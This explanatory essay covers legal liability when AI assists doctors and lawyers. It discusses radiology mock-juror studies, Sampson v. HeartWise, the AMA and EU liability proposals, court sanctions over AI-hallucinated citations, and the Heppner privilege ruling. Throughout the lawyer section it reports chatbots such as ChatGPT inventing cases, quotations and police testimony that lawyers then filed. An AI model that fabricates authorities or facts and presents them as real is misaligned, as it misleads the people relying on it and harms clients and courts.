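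The patient then has to show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have prevented the damage. Under the usual American rule, "probably" means more likely than not. He can succeed if prompt treatment prevents such damage in 60 of 100 patients, but he normally loses if it does so in only 40. Some states allow compensation for the lost chance even then.

The hospital may be liable for the radiologist's negligence if it employs the radiologist. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, so the man may also need a claim based on the hospital's own conduct. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested to Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and introduce AI poorly. Here, the hospital might have set the alert threshold so low that radiologists stopped trusting the flags. The man would have to prove that a careful hospital would have noticed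 the problem, and that a better threshold would have changed how the radiologist read his scan.

Most of the evidence for that claim would be in the hospital's test results and override records, so a hospital that measures how often its radiologists dismiss correct flags creates evidence that patients can use against it. But failing to test the software could itself be a breach.

The man has little claim against the developer, because the software found the bleed. If the software had cleared the scan and the radiologist had agreed, the man could sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law. Product liability law covers injuries from defective products and often does not require proof of carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

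He would also have to show that the software was defective. A single missed bleed would not prove this, because software with 90% sensitivity misses one bleed in ten even when it works as designed. He would have a better case if the developer knew the software often missed small bleeds and failed to warn hospitals. The developer would probably reply that the radiologist had the same scan and made the final decision.

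The standard of care can also change as more doctors use AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard may come to include AI, and an AMA brief on state policy raises the question of liability for *not* using AI tools. If the standard does change this way, a radiologist who reads a scan without AI might have to justify that decision.

### How mock jurors judged the radiologist

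Few real negligence cases have tested these questions, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In a study published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein told the university that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

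Penn State reports that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake. Telling jurors the AI's error rates also made them see the radiologist as less liable.

A jury can reasonably let an AI tool's error rates affect its verdict. Most flags for a rare condition are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. A clear result is much more reliable. If 1% of scans show a bleed and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 0.2% of the scans it clears will contain a bleed, so relying on a clear result looks more reasonable. But the jury cannot learn from error rates whether a careful radiologist could have seen the bleed on the scan in question.

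*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in 2026, describes an experiment with 282 participants that tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects judgments of liability. In the hypothetical case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% of participants thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that 22-point gap is roughly 11 to 33 points.

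The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the second look did not help the patient. Jurors may have seen it as a sign of care, though the experiment did not test their reasons. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, require a particular workflow or settle a case. They can help with the legal side of those decisions, but a hospital could introduce double review, lower its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds.

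### Accepting or rejecting the AI's treatment advice

Choosing a treatment, unlike detecting a bleed, often has no right answer, and AI may recommend one that most doctors would not choose. Legal scholars led by Nicholson Price argued in 2019 that American law could discourage doctors from following such advice, because the law tends to protect those who give standard care.

Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested this prediction in 2021 with a short invented case. Tacconelli and colleagues, a team that includes Tobia, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the case, a doctor treats a woman for ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the woman suffers harm. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated,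 from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Average rating | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts non-standard advice | Rejects non-standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

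The article misprints the physicians' rating of 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. The confidence intervals for the comparisons between this rating and the others confirm that 6.07 is correct.

All three groups rated the doctor as less reasonable for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, but for non-standard advice the choice made little difference. Two effects in the American figures may explain this. For either dose, the AI's support raised the average rating by about 0.4 points. Giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3, whether or not the AI agreed. A doctor who rejects standard advice loses both increases, because he or she gives the non-standard dose against the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommends the non-standard dose, the two effects nearly cancel out.

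The evidence for this pattern is weaker among the German physicians. The test of whether the effect of rejecting advice depended on the kind of advice was not significant (interaction P = 0.23). The physicians clearly preferred doctors who agreed with the AI, but the results do not show that they gave extra credit for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, like the other groups, considered both agreement with the AI and standard care. With only about 60 physicians per version, the data fit both that explanation and a simpler one, that physicians just favoured following the AI.

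The researchers also call the ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice "statistically equivalent". Their test treated differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, which is a wide margin, since the average effect of rejecting standard advice was smaller than that in all three groups. The confidence interval for US adults is more informative, running from 0.14 points in favour of rejecting the non-standard advice to 0.41 points in favour of accepting it. A large legal penalty for following such advice therefore looks unlikely in this case.

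This is good evidence against the prediction that malpractice law will generally stop doctors from using AI. It is less reassuring about safety, because agreeing with the AI tended to make the doctor look better in both sets of experiments, and doctors in some settings already accept wrong advice too often.

### From a vignette to a verdict

Even the lowest rating in the table, 4.73, is above the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have rejected the standard advice. A significant difference between two ratings therefore does not mean that a jury would find one doctor negligent and clear the other.

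The 72.9% support for the patient does not mean that patients would win 72.9% of trials. A jury of 12 with that level of support would start with about nine jurors favoring the patient and three favoring the radiologist, and they would then deliberate. Real jurors also hear days of testimony, see the scan and listen to experts who disagree. Many claims never reach a jury because the patient drops them or an insurer settles.

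Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer case and recruited physicians from four academic hospitals. They told participants to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, although causation is often the hardest thing to prove. They also excluded more than two-fifths of participants, mostly laypeople, under rules they had set in advance for unfinished surveys and failed attention checks.

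A doctor's overall legal risk depends on how often patients are harmed as well as on how jurors react. Suppose that a doctor who accepts all AI advice harms 20 patients and would lose half of the resulting cases, or ten. A doctor who checks the advice properly and harms 12 patients would lose fewer cases, about eight, even if harsher juries meant losing 70% of them. The vignettes measured only jurors' reactions, so they cannot show whether following AI is the safer legal strategy.

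### Sampson v. HeartWise

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, an appeal about heart-screening software. According to the opinion, published on Justia, Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

The clinic, Isaac Health, licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set criteria and marked each result normal or abnormal. HeartWise did not have a doctor review the report. It marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's owners, Dr Saylor, later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. Sampson's mother said that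 a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later from an inherited heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court sent part of the case back:

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | She accused it of errors in diagnosis and interpretation, which were the doctors' job |
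| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | No evidence that the material in its waiting room changed his decision |

The negligence claim against the doctors survived for a procedural reason, not because the judges thought the doctors had been careless. The court did not find anyone liable.

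Bettelheim says the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence provided that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court used it to work out which tasks belonged to HeartWise. But the negligence claim also failed because the widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly, used inaccurate criteria or designed the programme negligently. Her own heart specialist said he was not criticising HeartWise, and testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it.

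The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for accurate criteria and correct data entry. A patient who could prove that faulty software produced a false "normal" would therefore have a stronger claim, even under the same licence. The programme applied fixed medical criteria, so the ruling gives little guidance on a machine-learning model whose developer cannot fully explain its output.

### Licence terms and indemnities

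A clause that leaves decisions to doctors can make it harder for a patient to show that the developer had a duty to prevent the error. An indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, affects who pays in the end but not what the patient has to prove.

Suppose a court orders a hospital and a developer to pay $1 million each. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it may have to pay the full $2 million. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the hospital, the developer could end up paying the full amount, but only if it has the money or insurance to do so. A small clinic may have little power to negotiate either term.

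An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) criticises AI companies whose terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. The writer asks for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification". The writer says broad disclaimers worked for scheduling software but do not suit software that writes a suicide risk assessment. The argument is fair because the developer usually knows most about how the model fails. But a full indemnity would go too far if it also covered a clinician who signed the assessment without reading it.

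### Were the doctors a "moral crumple zone"?

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person who had little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

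The idea fits the Alabama case poorly because it requires the doctors to have had little control over what went wrong, and on the evidence they had a good deal. They could have refused to use the programme for someone of Sampson's age, ordered a full heart ultrasound or sent him to a cardiologist. Saylor read the electrocardiogram himself and judged it normal, while the widow's specialist said its quality was so poor that he would have repeated it. HeartWise also remained in the case, facing the fraud claim.

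The idea of a moral crumple zone does fit part of this case. The licence left the decisions with the clinic, but a report full of results marked "normal" may have discouraged anyone from asking what the tests could not detect. A nurse practitioner who had to pass on such a report, without the ultrasound images or the training to interpret them, would be a better example than the doctors who chose the programme.

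The mock-jury results are mixed evidence for Elish's idea that people tend to blame the nearest human for a machine's failure. If they do, jurors should be harsh on a radiologist who agreed with an AI that missed the bleed, but they were more lenient on that radiologist than on one who missed a bleed the AI had found. They were judging only the radiologist's conduct, though, so the experiment does not show how they would divide blame between the radiologist and the developer in a lawsuit against both.

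A clearer example of a moral crumple zone would be a hospital requiring its doctors to use an AI, giving them no way to check its inputs, and then blaming them for approving its output. The AMA is trying to change the law for cases like this.

### Who should pay? The competing proposals

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most US states, the healthcare provider is still liable when AI-assisted care harms a patient. He described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

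In October 2026, the AMA published a liability framework. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026). The framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

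In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible if it requires the use of a particular product and that product causes a harmful error. One of its examples of such an error is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to verify.

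The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from this protection, but its main principle is sensible. It would put responsibility on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a risk. That principle does not always favour physicians. A developer is best placed to find errors in the training data, and a hospital is best placed to notice that the model works badly on its patients, but the radiologist may be the only one who can see that the AI has marked a harmless blood vessel on a particular scan.

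The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, has put more of the responsibility on physicians in its principles. Ehrenfeld, speaking for the American Medical Association (AMA), told Law360 that the principles would make the physician solely liable and that the AMA preferred "shared liability". Cohen was surprised by how much the principles emphasised physicians.

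Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, saying that flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Each position has some merit, but together they could leave nobody monitoring the systems. A hospital can count the cases a model missed without seeing inside it. Epic's first sepsis model worked much better in some hospitals than in others, and a developer could not have learned this without the hospitals' data.

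The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through each member state's national law. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless.

Courts will be able to order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they will be able to presume a defect. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and that liability does not fall just because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm.

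These rules would help the man whose bleed both the AI and the radiologist missed, but he would still have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer that had disclosed a 10% miss rate could argue that this was one of the expected misses. The directive does not cover the radiologist's own negligence, which national law still governs.

### Checking and defensive testing

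Liability rules also affect how people behave before anyone gets hurt. They can encourage careful checking, but they can also lead to defensive testing, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. None of these proposals comes with a trial of its effects, so the table shows what the incentives suggest:

| Rule or proposal | Likely effect on checking | Likely effect on defensive testing |
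|---|---|---|
| Physician mainly liable | Physicians check more; developers have less reason to prevent errors | More tests, because an ignored flag looks bad in court |
| AMA protection for intended use | Hospitals and developers test more; physicians may check less | Fewer tests ordered from fear of a claim |
| Hospitals' view: vendors monitor | Vendors check more; hospitals may test less on their own patients | Little change for physicians |
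| AdvaMed's view: no added monitoring regardless of risk | Gradual decline may go unnoticed in products judged low-risk | Little change for physicians |
| EU directive | Developers test, update and warn more | Could rise if developers make software flag more cases |

The mock-jury results give radiologists a reason to order another test whenever the AI flags a scan. In the example where 1% of scans show a bleed, that would mean further tests for 107 of every 1,000 people, 99 of whom have no bleed. Some of this testing would be good care, since a missed bleed can be disastrous. But the extra scans cost money, expose patients to more radiation if they are CT scans, and delay care for others.

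Protecting physicians would reduce that pressure, but how it affects their checking depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require only a doctor's approval, a radiologist could approve every output in seconds and keep the protection. If the instructions require an independent reading, the protection would encourage careful work, and the hospital would have to allow enough time for it.

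Developers can also behave defensively. A developer that fears claims for missed bleeds can lower the alert threshold and leave radiologists to deal with the extra false alarms. This would improve the developer's legal position even if patients were no safer.

These rules could also leave a patient with brain damage unable to win a claim against either the physician or the developer. This could happen if the law protected a physician who used the software as intended, and the software was not defective because it had performed as its developer disclosed. The AMA's proposal that AI companies carry insurance would not help such a patient, because liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable.

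## How lawyers answer for AI-assisted work

A judge can punish a lawyer for an invented citation even if it made no difference to the case, because lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. Doctors, by contrast, usually answer in court for an AI-assisted mistake only if it injures a patient.

### Duties that apply to every tool

The American Bar Association (ABA) published its main ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion is only advice, since each state enforces its own conduct rules. It applies the ordinary duties of a lawyer to the new tools:

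| Duty | What it requires of a lawyer who uses AI |
|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and task require |
| Candour to the court | Make no false statement of law or fact, and correct any that reaches the court |
| Supervision | Set clear policies on AI, and see that junior lawyers and non-lawyers follow them |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering their information into a tool that learns from what users type |
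| Fair fees | When billing by the hour, charge only for time actually spent, including time spent checking |

Under ABA Formal Opinion 512, if a memo used to take five hours and now takes two, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only two. The opinion adds that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the guidance on confidentiality but says the opinion "misfires" on fees. The advice on flat fees looks doubtful, because a client who agreed to a price for a sound contract gets the same contract however long it took, and a lawyer who has to pass on every saving has little reason to invest in better tools.

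English judges have also relied on existing duties. In a housing claim against a London council, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. Two senior judges then considered whether to start contempt proceedings (Kingsley Napley, *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review*, 2025). They heard the case together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

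In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the judges found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have failed. They referred her and the solicitors to their regulators. They said that guidance alone was not enough, and that courts would in future ask whether managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

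The errors have continued. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by September 2026. In November, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If the report is right, a firm cannot control the risk just by approving a list of AI tools, because lawyers also come across AI output in ordinary searches.

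### Sanctions since Mata v. Avianca

The New York lawyers in Mata v. Avianca cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they began to tell the truth only after the judge had threatened one of them with sanctions.

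In later cases, American courts have punished evasive lawyers more heavily. Most of the cases below come from a review of court orders by Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data. The last comes from Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

| Case | What the lawyer did after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, New York, June 2023 | Stood by the invented cases | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
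| People v. Crabill, Colorado, November 2023 | Noticed before the hearing, kept quiet, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204 |
| Fletcher v. Experian, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Two lawyers filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
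| Employee's appeal, Eleventh Circuit, July 2026 | Did not explain where the citations came from | Some of the opponent's legal fees and a referral for possible discipline |

The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both wrote that the lawyers before them might have received lighter penalties had they been more candid. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case, in which a firm promptly admitted to two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court. These cases also differed in the number of false citations and the work they caused, so they do not show how much a prompt admission reduces a penalty. Prompt admission is still the best course, because the duty of candour requires a correction anyway.

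Regulators can also impose costs. In Ontario, a lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations has to pay the Law Society $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

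Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the rest involved other people, such as expert witnesses and judges. Courts tend to be more lenient with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on such litigants.

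Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Of its 587 entries for American lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

The database therefore cannot give an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divided about 40 million American cases filed since 2023 by the roughly 955 entries then in the database, and found one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. With Vaquill's later count, the same calculation gives about one per 27,000. Neither figure measures how often AI-assisted briefs are wrong, because nobody knows how many of those 40 million cases involved AI or how many errors went undetected.

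The trend is also uncertain. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. But Charlotin's worldwide figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding decisions to the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 recorded for the quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

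Charlotin mainly attributes the decline to better AI models, and thinks there are not many cases "all things considered". Errors may also be getting harder to spot. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's view that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law.

### How judges divide the blame

Out-of-state lawyers in an American federal case often work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to practise in that court, who may sign a brief that somebody else wrote. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility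 for its errors.

It is reasonable for courts to be lenient with a lawyer who accepts blame, but receiving a draft late is a poor excuse for signing it unchecked. A lawyer who has no time to check a brief can ask for an extension or refuse to sign. If courts routinely excused lawyers who received drafts late, lead counsel would have no reason to send them earlier, and the second lawyer's signature would not protect the client.

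Judge Sharion Aycock was much stricter in Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees. Both sides filed briefs with invented citations. In December 2025 the judge had to raise the problem herself, although opponents normally have a strong reason to expose each other's mistakes. Both legal teams corrected their filings and apologised at a hearing the next month, according to News From The States.

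On June 8, 2026, Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She barred the two non-Mississippi lawyers from her district's courts for two years and imposed fines totaling $8,000, as Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports. 404 Media's *Judge learns lawyers on both sides of case used AI* quotes her warning about "the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp". She accused neither client of wrongdoing, but both had to find new lawyers and lost their trial date.

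Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, was defending a New York client, Affable Avenue, in a trademark lawsuit. He three times filed documents with non-existent cases or misattributed quotations. The company lost the whole case in February 2026, when Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against it, writing that Feldman "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes" (Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026)). She objected to his repeated failure to verify what he filed, not to lawyers using AI for research and writing, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

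A default judgment stops a lawyer from further burdening the court and the other side, but the client suffers most of the harm. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice. As with an injured patient, causation is often hard to prove, because the client generally has to show that competent work would have produced a better result. If the company would have lost the trademark case anyway, it may recover little. Malpractice insurance may pay for such a claim, but policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, which the lawyer has to pay personally.

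Other judges have divided the penalty among everyone who signed. In Kansas, four lawyers in a patent case received fines totalling $12,000 for signing documents with fake citations and quotations (Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026)). In Pennsylvania, one of two lawyers had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

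### The partner, the junior and the legal technologist

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The lawyer remains responsible even after delegating the checks, as a partner in Delaware learned in Leiske v. Kidd.

Richard Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he used it to help draft and condense a brief, and left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, according to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal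 propositions. Rollo's "corrected" version removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

In November, the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees (Brinsa). The court evidently did not accept a specialist title as a substitute for reading the cases.

Junior lawyers who draft or check a brief also have duties. Under the ABA's model rules, they can follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable ethical question. Whether to cite a case that does not exist is not debatable, so a supervisor's instruction to file the brief is no defence. A junior without enough time to check should tell the partner which authorities remain unread. The partner then has to allow more time, read them or remove the passages that rely on them.

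A legal technologist who configures an AI tool owes the firm careful work under their employment contract. That includes testing the tool, telling lawyers what its citation checks miss, and confirming how the supplier handles client information. If a faulty setting disables a citation check, the technologist may have caused the error, but the lawyer who signed the filing still answers to the court.

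American lawyer discipline generally does not apply to technologists who have no law licence to suspend. The conduct rules instead make the firm's managers and supervising lawyers responsible for reasonable oversight of non-lawyers. The technologist can still lose their job or face a claim from the firm. In England, by contrast, the solicitors' regulator can bar a non-lawyer from working for law firms without its permission if their conduct makes them unsuitable. A technologist who is a qualified lawyer remains subject to professional discipline in both countries, even in a purely technical job.

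### When client facts go into a public chatbot

The duty of confidentiality covers almost everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, so it is much broader than privilege. A lawyer who types a client's story into a public chatbot may breach this duty even if no opponent sees it. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department attorney who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two under a court's protective order and records with employees' medical information. The department's investigators referred the case for possible discipline.

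Clients can also damage their own cases by using AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. He later gave the material to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude when they searched his home, and prosecutors asked to read them.

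Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled in February that they could. His reasons on attorney-client privilege were:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner was not communicating with one.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
3. Heppner was not using Claude to obtain legal advice from a lawyer. His lawyers had not asked him to use it, and giving them the results later could not make the conversations privileged.

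Rakoff also ruled that the documents were not protected as work product, the material that lawyers or people working for them prepare for litigation. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them. Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

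The opinion leaves open one possible exception. If a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have counted as the lawyer's agent, like an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances. Rakoff did not have to decide this, so relying on it is risky for a lawyer. A business tool whose supplier promises not to train on or disclose client data would at least weaken his second reason.

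AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's decision with Warner v. Gilbarco, in which a federal court in Michigan had protected a litigant's AI-assisted work a week earlier. Much of the difference arose because the Warner plaintiff had no lawyer, and the federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares for litigation as well as material from a lawyer. The Michigan court also treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not disclose the work to an opponent, while Rakoff treated it as a third party. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor* defends Rakoff's view.

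Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling threatens access to legal services, and ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. This is a strong objection to the reasoning about confidentiality, because a client who needs software to understand a lawyer's letter is trying to use legal advice, not to publish it. It is a weaker objection to the result, since Heppner wrote his reports without his lawyers asking him to. Neither ruling binds other courts, so for now a lawyer should warn every client at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a public chatbot.

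### Do penalties deter careless filing?

Feldman's repeated errors show that warnings do not stop everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order about a lawyer with nearly 40 years in practice who could give no valid reason for not checking his citations. He asked for a "modest deterrent penalty of $950" because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

These are extreme cases, and nobody can count the lawyers who checked their work after reading about such fines. Better models could explain the recent fall in Charlotin's figures even if lawyers were no more careful.

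Fines alone seem a weak incentive to check AI-assisted work. If skipping the checks on a brief saves $1,500 of a lawyer's time, and one such brief in ten leads to the median penalty of $3,000, the expected fine is $300, a fifth of the saving. The expected fine would exceed the saving only if the chance of a fine were above 50%. Suspension, publicity and lost clients do far more damage, but a hurried lawyer may not expect to be caught. The temptation to skip the checks is probably greatest for lawyers on a fixed fee, who cannot bill a client for the extra hours.

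Certification is the least burdensome alternative. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI certification but declined to adopt one. A signature already carries much the same promise, so certification will not stop someone who signs without reading. It may help people representing themselves, who are less likely to know that they must check their citations. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the sanctioned firm, for two years.

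Courts would be more likely to detect AI errors if they checked filings automatically. Software can compare every citation with a database as soon as a filing arrives, and Charlotin has built such a reference checker. These checks should catch most invented cases and quotations, but they could easily miss misdescribed cases like those in the "corrected" Leiske brief, and they would not catch invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

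Holding firms liable puts pressure on the people who control deadlines, staffing and tools. Federal rules already make firms jointly responsible for many violations of the duty to check, except in unusual circumstances. A New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated citations (Loudon, 2026). In Maine, a judge instead ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create clear procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026).

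Holding firms liable adds little when a lawyer practises alone, as Feldman did. In larger firms, the effect depends on what judges accept as grounds for leniency. If a written policy and a training course are enough, firms will produce them, and Rollo's firm had both. A judge could instead ask for a record of who opened each authority and when, which a firm can produce only if someone read the authorities.
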